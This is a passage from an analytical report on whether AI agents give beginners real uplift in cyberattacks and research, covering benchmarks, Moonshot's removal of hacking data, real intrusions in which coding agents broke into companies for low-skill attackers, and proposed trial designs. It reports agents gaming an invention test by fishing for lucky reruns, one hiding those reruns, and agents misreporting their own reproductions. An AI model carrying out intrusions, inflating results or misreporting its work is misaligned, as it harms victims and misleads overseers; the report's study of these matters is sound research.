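Finding flaws is also largely a matter of labour. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main risk from AI in cyberattacks is that it reduces the time and money needed for stages that were once too slow or expensive for less sophisticated attackers. One example they give is searching for an unknown flaw, which can take specialists months. On this view, an agent that reads code continuously for a week is doing known work cheaply. In their own tests, on a much weaker model from Google, they found more speed and scale for attackers but no disruptive change.

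I would not conclude from this that finding flaws is just more execution.

Whether a flaw is public matters to defenders, whatever its class, because a company can usually patch a disclosed flaw but can't patch one that only the attacker knows about. An agent that uses only familiar methods can therefore still give an attacker an undisclosed flaw that the company can't protect against by patching quickly.

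### Taking attack material out of the training

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported withholding knowledge in a different way, by keeping it out of a model's training. Moonshot was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the files that let anyone run and modify the model. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and practice exercises but kept general coding skills. It said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

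*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released version and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. A rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, which is below the version without the cuts but above the released one.

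The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, leaving a gain of 48 points. The obvious interpretation is that exploiting flaws depends mostly on general skill at programming and at working through long tasks, which a developer can't remove without spoiling the product. If so, this is good evidence for the execution explanation, because the model got much better at attacks even though it was trained mostly on other things.

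Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training on top. The new model presumably retained what K3 had already learned about attacks, so the experiment only shows what happens when a developer stops teaching the subject, which is different from never having taught it. Ordinary programming material also contains a lot about security, since programmers fix flaws and explain the fixes. And if Moonshot's test supplies descriptions of the flaws, as many exploit benchmarks do, those descriptions would replace some of the missing knowledge.

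The coding scores don't fully explain the higher exploit score either. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% and K3 scored 55.95%, a gain of about 5 points, while the exploit score rose by 48. The two scales aren't comparable, and a small improvement at every step can greatly increase the number of long tasks an agent finishes. Still, something other than ordinary coding ability may have improved, such as persistence or tool use.

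Comparisons between models give some support to the general-skill explanation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published scores for seven models on an exploit benchmark and a standard software-engineering benchmark, and the correlation between the two is about 0.88. But seven models is a small sample, and better models tend to be better at everything. CyberGym also provides a counterexample. Three small models tuned for software engineering did well on the benchmark they were tuned for but reproduced at most 2% of CyberGym's flaws, so training a model to fix ordinary bugs evidently isn't enough.

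Kimi K3 was good at programming but poor at exploiting software flaws. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32% on a benchmark that gives the agent a known flaw to exploit. In 41 tasks, it never reached the most serious outcome, full control over what the target program runs, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average. K3 was given the flaw in every task, so it failed because it couldn't use that knowledge.

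The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this weakness with an American allegation that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. A model trained on another's answers may learn little about attacks if those answers seldom discuss them. This explanation is speculation, but if it is right, K3's training already included little material about attacks, and its 33.3% result is a poor measure of what general coding skill can achieve.

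A cleaner experiment would train two models from scratch, one with attack material and one without, and test both with and without descriptions, but this would be extremely expensive for models of this size. The released K3.1 Pro is still good at carrying out attacks. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks.

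## Rebuilding published research compared with inventing new methods

An agent that finds an unknown software flaw may have used a decades-old method, so finding one is weak evidence that the agent can invent methods. Ordinary research tasks better separate rebuilding from invention, because researchers can give an agent a finished paper and ask it to rebuild the work, or give it only the problem and see whether it devises its own method. Machine learning suits such tests because the experiments run entirely on computers.

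### Marking a rebuilt paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference. The agent reads a paper, writes the code from scratch and supplies a script that runs the experiments. It can search the web but can't use the original authors' code. The researchers then run the script on a fresh machine, which helps expose results that the agent typed in instead of computing.

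PaperBench gives partial credit for replicating a paper. The original authors helped break their papers down into 8,316 small requirements, each concerning whether the code looks right, whether it ran, or whether the results match. A language model grades each requirement as pass or fail, and the score is a weighted average. A score of 21% therefore doesn't mean the agent replicated one paper in five. If code carried 40% of the marks, an agent could score 40% without reproducing any results.

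The best score in the main 2025 test was 21.0%, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2% and GPT-4o scored 4.1%. When the researchers stopped o1 from finishing early, its score rose to 24.4%, and on a version of the test that marks only the code it reached 43.4%. It was evidently much better at writing plausible code than at reproducing the published results. On three of the papers, people who had a machine learning PhD or were studying for one scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model started faster but made little progress after the first hour.

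Those models are now several generations old. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a stricter test on 100 papers from a 2025 conference. Each paper has one target number, such as an accuracy of 79.42% on a standard set of images, and the agent has to come close to it in an experiment it ran itself. Agents get whatever the authors released.

| What the authors released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
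|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

These percentages are based on whole results, so they aren't comparable with PaperBench's. They also provide little evidence about the strongest models, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. On CORE-Bench, an older test in which agents only rerun released code, recent models have scored close to the maximum.

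The fall from 41% to 15% doesn't isolate how much the code helps, because each row of the table covers different papers. Authors who release no code may describe their methods less carefully, or report results that nobody could reproduce. In an earlier effort that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, people working without the authors' code reproduced only 162 of 255 papers. Nobody has tried to reproduce the RECLAIM papers by hand on the same machines. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully and still missed the target, and the cause could be the agent, the paper or chance. Testing the same agent on papers that have code, both with the code available and with it hidden, would measure the code's effect more directly.

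### Filling in what the paper leaves out

PaperBench gives agents a page of clarifications from each paper's original authors, roughly the kind of help the laser builders got by phoning a working laboratory. Its scores therefore measure how well agents carry out a method when the authors have already filled some of the gaps in the paper.

RECLAIM doesn't provide those clarifications, and its papers often omit practical details. Salunkhe and colleagues could take the computing time for the chosen experiment directly from only 20 of the 100 papers and had to estimate it for the other 80. For seven papers, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the text.

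Agents fill such gaps by guessing, and they can test those guesses against the numbers in the paper. In the successful runs that had to rebuild part of a method, the agent checked that part against a reported number before using much computing time on it. The most common mistake, made in 63 runs, was writing the method without checking any of it. Lack of computing time was rarely the problem, since failed runs used 29% of their allowance on average.

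The agents' reports of their own success were also unreliable. They listed 128 reproductions, while grading confirmed 73. One model overreported, listing 43 when it had 10, but the strongest model underreported, listing 19 when it had 27. A beginner who relied on an agent's report would often be wrong about whether the method had worked.

### Finding a method without the paper

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test of invention that Epoch AI published in October 2026. Epoch chose a training method that people had published in January and asked models that had never seen it to invent something as good. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

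The human method is called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). A common way to train a language model is to have it attempt a problem and tell it only whether it succeeded. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how SDPO also uses feedback, such as an error message. The same model is given its answer along with the feedback and rates each piece of the text again. Training then moves the model towards the new ratings, so it learns which parts of the answer were wrong.

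| Model | Access to SDPO | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | 2% of SDPO's gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably saw the paper in training | Best score, but short of SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably saw the paper in training | Better than the older models, but short of SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5, second test | Had the paper's text | Short of SDPO |

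A generous reading would put Sol's figure at 35%, but Sol's method slowed training, so Owen and Bye compare scores after similar amounts of time and get 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. The 2% for Fable 5, which is no real improvement, comes from the full report of the same title by Owen (2026).

Both models also inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance, and they acknowledged this in their written reasoning. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the reruns out of its write-up. Epoch's researchers had to check every result, which a beginner couldn't have done.

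Astra is both a stronger model than Sol and a better-informed one, so the gap between the older and newer models can't be attributed to knowing the method alone. Suppose Astra had reached 60% of SDPO's gain (an invented figure). Its extra 45 points over Sol could have come from remembering the paper, from better programming or from both. Owen and Bye think memory explains most of Astra's actual score, and they have some evidence for this, since Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO" and partly rebuilt the method. That evidence shows where the idea came from, but not what Sol would have scored with it.

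The newer models' failure to match SDPO is more informative. They had both advantages, so knowing about the method wasn't enough. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad experiments. Fable 5's second test is stronger evidence because the same model was given the paper and still couldn't match the published result. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as does having them.

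Alibaba says its Qwen3.8-Max model has reproduced published experiments and devised methods that beat the originals. This is a company's account of its own product, and improving a published method after reproducing it is a different task from inventing that method without having seen the paper.

Epoch's comparison also sets a rather high bar for the models. SDPO is an idea that worked, and we don't know how many research groups tried other ideas in the same months and failed. A fairer human comparison would give several competent teams the same 3,000 hours and count how many found anything as good. The test also covers only one invention, and it will soon be out of date, because once new models have trained on the paper, Epoch will need another method that isn't in their training data.

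### Six days on an open question

In Epoch's test, success meant a higher score, but much research has no such number to aim at. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from.

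The agents had six days, $3,000 for using the model, further credit for experiments and full internet access. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines. They did all the engineering except for one bug in the surrounding software, which the researchers had to fix. The researchers nevertheless rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

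The agents failed mainly because of how they pursued their ideas. Both authors said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, but the agents tested these on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the first results were poor, and settled for weaker ones. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats to their existing work. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, much like the RECLAIM agents that stopped early.

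The agents had promising ideas and could write the code, but they couldn't tell which ideas were worth another week of work. A skilled researcher would have known that a bad result on a tiny dataset is weak evidence against an idea. This kind of judgement doesn't fit neatly under either execution or new knowledge.

The reviewers may have been harsh, because they had spent months on their own answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. There was also no human team working for the same six days as a comparison. But the faults were fairly plain (both papers exceeded the conference's page limit), and GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's own coding agent, repeated nearly all of them on one of the questions. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who gave a prediction expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents handled the engineering better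 than that.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) suggests that models show better judgement when someone else has chosen the problem. In its eight machine learning tasks, the model only designs and interprets experiments, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, does the programming. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much experimental computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). But Opus 5.5 is newer than the model Kirgis and colleagues used, so we can't tell how much of the better result comes from the model and how much from being given the problem.

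Other tests with a fixed score give similar results. Prime Intellect has agents try to train a small language model in fewer steps, telling them only that a better method exists. Kirgis and colleagues cite its work among several cases where agents beat skilled people. Most of the winning changes refine the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the model during training. These changes are new in that the agent had to find them, but most researchers would probably call them improvements to a known method.

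### Problems that nobody had solved

In 2026, AI repeatedly solved problems that had defeated the best specialists for decades, which suggests it can do more than carry out old ideas. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

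Credit for the idea is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a human idea at enormous scale, and the case is weaker evidence of invention. Buckmaster and Alpöge also relied heavily on AI for their own proof, which needs no outside force and was released in November.

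Other results also support the case for invention. In early November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, with a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reported that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a count posted on LessWrong in December, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. Counterexamples, which take more patience than insight to find, made up only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, slightly less than their share of human results over the past decade.

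Some of these proofs may combine known techniques in ways nobody had tried, but mathematicians count such results as new when people produce them. It is hard to maintain that AI supplies only retrieval and execution when it proves results that had never been published.

Cryptography is closer to the harmful uses that worry AI developers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's staff found with Claude Mythos Preview. The first weakens HAWK, a proposed lattice-based digital signature scheme. Estimates in The Hacker News (2026) imply that the attack reduces the work needed to recover a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK by a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. The second attack targets a shortened form of the widely used AES cipher. A cryptography blog post, *Some notes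 about Anthropic's new results* (2026), called the two results "very different in quality".

Neither attack affects systems in use, because HAWK is only a candidate and the full AES cipher remains unbroken. Anthropic also said the HAWK attack did not extend to lattice cryptography in general. On 30 November it published four more papers with results from an internal Claude model. One presents a faster quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. The other three support the security of some lattice systems, The Record reported in December in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. A panel of cryptographers found that the new algorithm does not break the current US standards, though the panel expects the attack to improve.

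### Could a beginner have done it?

The HAWK work is the best case for asking whether a beginner could use a model to invent a new method, because the human contribution sounds so small. According to Willison (2026), people mainly encouraged the model to find something worth publishing and not to give up, and anyone can tell a model to keep trying. The model worked for 60 hours, at an estimated cost of $100,000.

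But that encouragement came from an Anthropic researcher, who presumably could tell when a finding was not yet worth publishing. Anthropic says another researcher first built the software that let Claude work alone on the AES attack. Beginners also had no access to Mythos Preview, and few have $100,000 to spend on an attempt that may fail. Professionals also produced the mathematical results, two of them from companies with far more computing power or better models than the public could use.

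Some of these obstacles will shrink as models become cheaper and companies release successors to the ones they held back. Computer-checked proofs also reduce the need for expertise, because even a beginner can use the checker to find out whether an argument is valid. The beginner would still have to know that the formal statement means what they think it means. Outside mathematics there is often no such checker, and a worthless method can look convincing, as Fable 5's lucky reruns show.

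Beginners can benefit from a new attack without discovering it themselves. If an AI invents one and someone publishes it, an ordinary coding assistant may be able to help a beginner carry it out. A study that looked only at the beginner would record this as help with execution, even though an AI had invented the method.

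## Intrusions by people with little skill

Some evidence about beginners comes from real break-ins, where the attackers chose their own targets and there was no control group. The most detailed case became public in June 2026, when the security researchers OALABS described an attacker who broke into at least 14 companies while doing very little of the work himself.

OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who ran two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on someone else's server. The server's owner noticed, copied the attacker's whole working folder and gave it to OALABS. The folder contained more than 1,000 agent sessions, with the attacker's requests and the agents' actions and written reasoning.

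OALABS could follow both an attacker's requests to the AI and the results of the attack, which investigators rarely can. An AI company can read its customers' requests but often can't tell whether an attack worked, while a victim's security team sees the damage but not the requests that led to it.

### Fourteen companies

The attacker supplied the targets, the goals and some login details, but mostly gave vague instructions and let Claude work out the rest. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that Claude looked for ways in, wrote the code, checked that it had access and collected data. It also wrote a report on each successful break-in, estimating what the data might be worth. Codex played a smaller part, mainly in research and reviewing reports, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation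 and Data Theft*.

VPNCentral reports that Claude worked with software flaws that were already public, so it was finding and applying published knowledge. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it needed a new kind of attack.

It is harder to say how little the attacker knew. OALABS concluded that he "did not need to be an expert operator". He asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which contained his full name, location and education, and later confirmed his home internet address to it. These mistakes show that he was careless about secrecy, but not necessarily that he was unskilled at breaking into computers. Help Net Security mentions that the résumé listed his education but does not report what he had studied, so he may have had some technical training. His vague requests are ambiguous evidence too, because experienced programmers also write them when an agent can manage without the detail.

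He had also stolen his copy of Claude from a software developer, whose server he got into in February 2026, and his folder held other people's copies as well. So before he had that copy, he could already get into servers or knew someone who could. He may have used an earlier stolen agent to get in.

Without AI, he might still have got into some of the 14 companies by using free collections of attack programs, which cover many public flaws. Neither Help Net Security nor VPNCentral reports whether ready-made programs existed for the flaws he used. Even if they did, he would have had to match each program to a target, fix what went wrong and search the stolen data himself. Little in his requests suggests he could have done this at 14 companies, so the agent probably made a large difference. OALABS thinks other AI models could probably have done the same work, but that doesn't show how he would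 have done without any.

The logs can also make AI look more important than it was. Suppose 1,000 beginners attack companies with an agent and 20 get in, while 1,000 similar beginners use free tools and 15 get in. The first group's logs would show AI doing nearly all the work in all 20 break-ins, although it added only five. Reading those logs more closely wouldn't correct this, because they contain no information about the second group.

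Still, the case addresses two doubts about RAND's retest, in which researchers ran a coding agent against targets built for an exercise. This attacker was not a researcher, and the companies were real. He used Claude Opus 4.5, which is slightly older than the models RAND tested. The case can't provide a success rate because Help Net Security doesn't report how many companies he attacked without getting in. It also found no confirmation in the logs that he made any money.

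### Six hundred devices and many failures

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes an earlier attacker whose limits are better documented. This Russian-speaking person, or perhaps small group, got into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. AWS found no sign that the attacker had exploited a software flaw in the devices. The campaign relied on basic security lapses by their owners.

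AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker could run standard hacking tools and automate routine jobs, but struggled to build or repair anything during a live attack. At least two commercial AI services supplied the plans, the commands and a large amount of custom software. AWS found the AI's commands technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan.

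The attacker recorded repeated failures in their own notes. Some targets had already patched the flaw the attacker tried to exploit, and others had never had it. AWS concludes that the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest, automated attack routes, and moved on to easier victims when a network was well defended.

In the 14-company case, Claude Code could deal with errors itself by reading a failed result and trying something else. Amazon's attacker seems to have used AI more as an adviser and programmer, and got stuck when the advice didn't fit. RAND's participants got stuck with chatbots in much the same way. The comparison between the two attackers is loose, because they also differed in their targets and perhaps in skill.

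In this case the attacker would probably have had some success without AI. The techniques were well known, the attacker could already use standard tools, and AWS names several free ones that did part of the work. AWS thinks that AI mainly added scale, and that reaching so many devices would previously have taken a larger and more skilled team. That is an experienced judgement, but nobody measured it. The amount of code is a poor guide to how much the AI helped. AWS was struck by how much custom software there was, which would normally suggest a well-funded group of developers, but it also found that a lot of the AI's work had gone into formatting and that one of the main tools failed in unusual situations.

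The 600 figure counts devices, and some organisations had several. AWS reports that the attacker broke into the central account systems of several organisations, but it gives no total and rates the attacker's progress after getting in as shallow overall. This campaign may therefore have done less damage than the gap between 600 and 14 suggests.

### What Anthropic reported in 2025

People often cite an earlier case as evidence that AI lets beginners carry out serious attacks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms, some above $500,000, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. VPNCentral presents the 14-company case as a second example of AI letting a beginner carry out serious attacks.

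Anthropic calls the operation sophisticated, and the criminal had given Claude a file describing how he preferred to work, which a beginner wouldn't have been able to write. Claude did make important decisions, including which data to take, and Anthropic argues that one person could now have the impact of a whole criminal team. That would be a large uplift, but the person receiving it was apparently already experienced.

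In the report's separate low-skill case, a person in Britain used Claude to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic believes this person couldn't have written or fixed the difficult parts without help. The report describes the adverts and prices but identifies no buyers or victims.

Anthropic inferred from the seller's requests to Claude that the seller lacked the skill. That inference is risky, because another case in the same report involved a Russian-speaking developer who relied heavily on Claude to write malicious software despite having strong knowledge of Windows internals. People who delegate coding may be unable to do it themselves, or they may just find delegating quicker.

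Criminals could already rent ransomware, so the seller's customers gained little that they couldn't get elsewhere. The seller probably gained more, because starting such a business had required either programming skill or a partner who had it. If the product worked, its buyers didn't need to use AI, much as Firesheep's users didn't need to know about networks. A count of attackers who use AI would therefore miss buyers who used only the finished product.

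### A familiar break-in with one new part

The security company Huntress investigated a break-in on 3 June 2026 in which AI played a much smaller role. The attacker logged in with stolen credentials, ran an AI-written script that listed the network's users and computers, and then used ready-made programs to find and copy files. *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* (Mascellino, 2026) dates the company's account to 8 July.

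Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* gives good reasons for thinking that an AI wrote the script. The script's title included the words "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that someone had kept pasting error messages into a chat until the script ran without errors. It tried five ways of finding the network's main server, where a human programmer would have chosen one or two. It still contained an example server name that the attacker was supposed to replace.

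Huntress concludes that AI "isn't changing the game" in this incident, and the details support that. Well-known tools do the same job as the script, and the attacker had already got in without it and would almost certainly have succeeded without it too. Huntress also thinks that AI makes such attacks faster and lets less skilled people produce their own tools, though it measured neither effect. It adds that security software recognises the well-known tools, while nobody had seen this script before. A new script could therefore help an attacker at a company whose defences depend on recognising files.

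The unedited placeholder suggests a careless attacker, and perhaps an unskilled one. But skilled groups also use mediocre AI-written code, so finding it doesn't show that the attacker was a beginner. VPNCentral's *IBM finds ‘Slopoly,’ likely AI-generated malware linked to Hive0163 ransomware attack* reports that IBM linked a technically unimpressive program, probably written with AI, to an established extortion group that had several other tools of its own.

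### Twelve files out of 405

Individual cases can't show how common any of this is. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched customers' computers for 405 malicious files that had some connection to AI. It found 12 of them, or 3%. Unit 42 concludes that most AI malware exists only in research collections and test systems.

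The 405 files came from the company's own analysis service, the public malware collection VirusTotal and published research. Unit 42 deliberately included anything linked to AI, even ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in its file name. The largest group was demonstrations, many by researchers. Other files came from companies testing their own defences.

Most of the files never reached a victim because nobody had tried to send them to one, so the 3% figure does not measure how often criminals who use AI succeed. It is useful for correcting the assumption that every AI malware file in a public collection is an attack, and Unit 42 mainly uses it for that.

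The 12 files are also a mixture. Eight are versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that researchers believe was written partly with AI. (Unit 42 mentions seven in its text but lists eight, the number needed to reach 12.) Another file was included because criminals had distributed it alongside AI-themed bait. The 12 files represent five programs, not all of which were clearly written with AI.

Counting files is also a poor way to measure harm. One of the 12 files, a fake recipe app, appeared at more than 50 organisations. It counts only once in the 3%, although it reached far more computers than most of the others. Unit 42 reports that its products blocked the app every time. "Reached a working machine" therefore doesn't mean that an attack succeeded.

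A bigger problem is that Unit 42 published the count in August 2026, but its search of customers' computers covered only December 2024 to June 2025. The search could not have found any file that first appeared after that. The period ended before Anthropic's report on the 17 organisations came out, and well before the attacks that Amazon and OALABS described.

A search for known files would also miss much of what those attackers did. An AI can write a new script for each victim, as it did in the Huntress case, and that script won't match anything in a collection. A coding agent that types commands into a victim's server may leave no malware to collect. All 14 break-ins could have happened on the networks of Palo Alto's customers without adding to the 12 files.

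A useful comparison would be the share of ordinary malware that reaches the same customers. AI malware would look typical if 3% of conventional files in public collections also reached them, but unusually unsuccessful if 30% did. Unit 42 doesn't give this comparison, and it didn't assess the skill of the people behind the files, so the count is weak evidence of how much AI helps beginners.

### Does the attacker's skill still matter?

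Two larger collections of cases seem to conflict on this. In August 2026 Talos, the security research group at the network company Cisco, published a study of AI logs that attackers had accidentally left exposed. Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. Beginners got software that technically worked but did little, and they couldn't improve it, while skilled attackers built systems that surprised the researchers.

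Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation.

Talos assessed the quality of the attackers' software and operations. Guru and colleagues instead combined the attacker's profile, the help Claude gave and the observed or potential harm into a score. They warn that this score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. A beginner who asks for something very dangerous can score highly and still fail.

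Talos judged people's skill and their results from the same logs, so someone whose project worked badly may have looked less skilled for that reason. Guru and colleagues avoided this by removing skill from the score before comparing the two. But they included only accounts with enough recorded activity to classify, and people who gave up after an hour would rarely qualify. If those people were mostly beginners, leaving them out would make skill look less important than it is.

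Guru and colleagues also found that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They think low- and mid-skill attackers were increasingly using Claude during live attacks, though they say better detection may explain part of the rise. Most of the activity still came early in an attack, and only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move through a network after getting in. This resembles the early gains in RAND's chatbot trial, but Anthropic was also closing these accounts, and attackers could not use an account for the later stages if it was closed during the preparations.

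Talos describes one of the few cases in which the number of attempts can be roughly estimated. An attacker with modest programming skill but some experience running such operations used AI to turn published research into a system for stealing passwords and keys. One target list contained 9,180 machines, and the files held material from 54 targets. If the attacker tried every machine on the list, about 0.6% of the attempts produced something, which is a very low rate but still a lot of victims for one person.

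In another Talos case, an attacker with AI on his servers secretly used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The operation made money and had 582 machines at its peak. The recovered conversations show the AI maintaining servers and fixing code, but they don't link it to the creation of the mining software.

### Whose attacks become public

OALABS, Amazon and Talos all learned so much because the attackers left their files where others could find them. Careful attackers, who are probably more skilled on average, don't do this. The published cases therefore overstate the share of AI-assisted attacks that come from people with little skill, perhaps by a lot.

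Beginners who fail are even harder to detect. If someone asks an agent to break into a company, fails and gives up, there is no victim to call an investigator. Anthropic or OpenAI might notice the account, but not if the person was running an open model on their own computer. The incidents can therefore show that some people with little skill now succeed with AI, but not what fraction do.

A rise in cases would also be hard to interpret. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that limited access, high costs and a lack of reasons to change had slowed criminals' use of AI, and that these obstacles were starting to fall. If criminals switch to AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway, reports of AI-assisted crime will increase even if total crime stays the same.

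Nearly all of these investigators also have something to sell. Palo Alto Networks found that its existing products stop AI malware, and Huntress found that attackers are outgrowing the kind of older defences that its own product improves on. Amazon's advice to potential victims includes a list of Amazon services. Anthropic has mixed incentives, because a report that criminals can do a lot with Claude both embarrasses the company and advertises the model. These interests are a reason for caution about claims of what attackers could never have done before AI, since none of the companies had a way to test them. They don't cast doubt on the dates, the files or the number of victims, which other people can often check.

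## How a study can tell the explanations apart

Investigators can read what the person who attacked the 14 companies asked Claude to do, but they can't rerun the attacks without Claude. In an experiment, researchers decide who gets AI, so they can compare how people do with and without it. If they also decide who gets the published technique, they can learn something about how the AI helped.

### Four groups and a tide table

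Suppose researchers recruit beginners who have never programmed or studied tides, and give them two days to produce a correct tide table for a real harbour. Half of them receive a textbook chapter that explains the method and lists the harbour's numbers. Half of the people with the chapter, and half of those without it, also get a coding assistant. Chance decides who gets what, and everyone can use ordinary web search. The task is harmless, and the official table shows who got it right. In this invented example, the following shares of each group succeed:

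| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chapter supplied | 5% | 40% | 35 points |
| Chapter supplied | 15% | 45% | 30 points |

The assistant still adds 30 points for people who already have the chapter, so the chapter can replace only about a seventh of the gain from the assistant. Most of that gain therefore comes from something other than retrieval.

A study needs both rows. A trial with only the top row finds a large uplift but can't show where it comes from. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the source on their longest task, so that task has only the bottom row and can't show what the source changed.

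AI multiplies the success rate by eight without the chapter and by three with it. These ratios make the chapter look far more important than percentage points do, so researchers should choose between the two measures before they see the results.

The quality of the chapter matters too. A badly written chapter leaves the assistant plenty to explain, and the design would then count that explanation as execution help instead of retrieval help. In *Restructure This* (2026), a test of guides for newcomers to a software project, presentation seems to have mattered a great deal. People with a clear visual guide completed 20 of 21 tasks without a chatbot, while people with the ordinary documents completed 13 of 21, although all of them chose to use ChatGPT. Each group had only seven people, but the result is a good reason to try the chapter out on other beginners first. Researchers with a larger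 budget could give some people a plain version and others a carefully explained one, to measure finding and understanding separately.

None of the four groups isolates encouragement, the possibility that people with AI try more often. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends recording active time, idle time and the number of revisions, and reporting results with and without an adjustment for time. If the AI group worked twice as long as the control group and succeeded equally often per hour, encouragement would be a good explanation. The adjustment needs care because people also work longer when they are stuck. The paper also recommends giving the control group an identical screen with the AI features switched off, so that researchers don't credit the AI with the benefits of a more convenient program.

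### Tasks with no published method

Comparing the four groups can't show whether the AI supplied new knowledge either. Someone who succeeds with both the chapter and the assistant may have followed the chapter or used a better method that the AI invented, and the success rate would be the same in both cases.

To detect new knowledge, researchers also need tasks that have no published method. The best are problems that somebody has solved but whose solution is still unpublished, since the researchers then know that a solution exists. Suppose oceanographers have worked out how to predict a surge that the standard tide method misses in one harbour. Before they publish their method, one group of people tries to predict the surge with AI, a second group tries without it, and a third gets both AI and the unpublished method.

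The third group makes a failure easier to interpret. If people with AI fail without the method but succeed once they have it, they lacked the idea. If they fail either way, the task was too hard to carry out, and the result is poor evidence about invention. Withholding the description of a known software flaw allows a similar comparison, although that description is already public.

If nobody succeeds without AI and 8 of 40 people succeed with it, the AI may have found an obscure article that the oceanographers had missed, so specialists would have to read the eight solutions and search the literature. Experts should take part as well as beginners, because experts can try every published method they know.

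Researchers will need new tasks once models have trained on the published answer, as with Epoch AI's test of invention. Keeping these tasks harmless is also especially important, because a success can create a method nobody had before.

### The agent on its own

One more group has no human participants. The researchers give an agent the same task, tools and time limit, along with a short request in a beginner's words, and run it perhaps 200 times.

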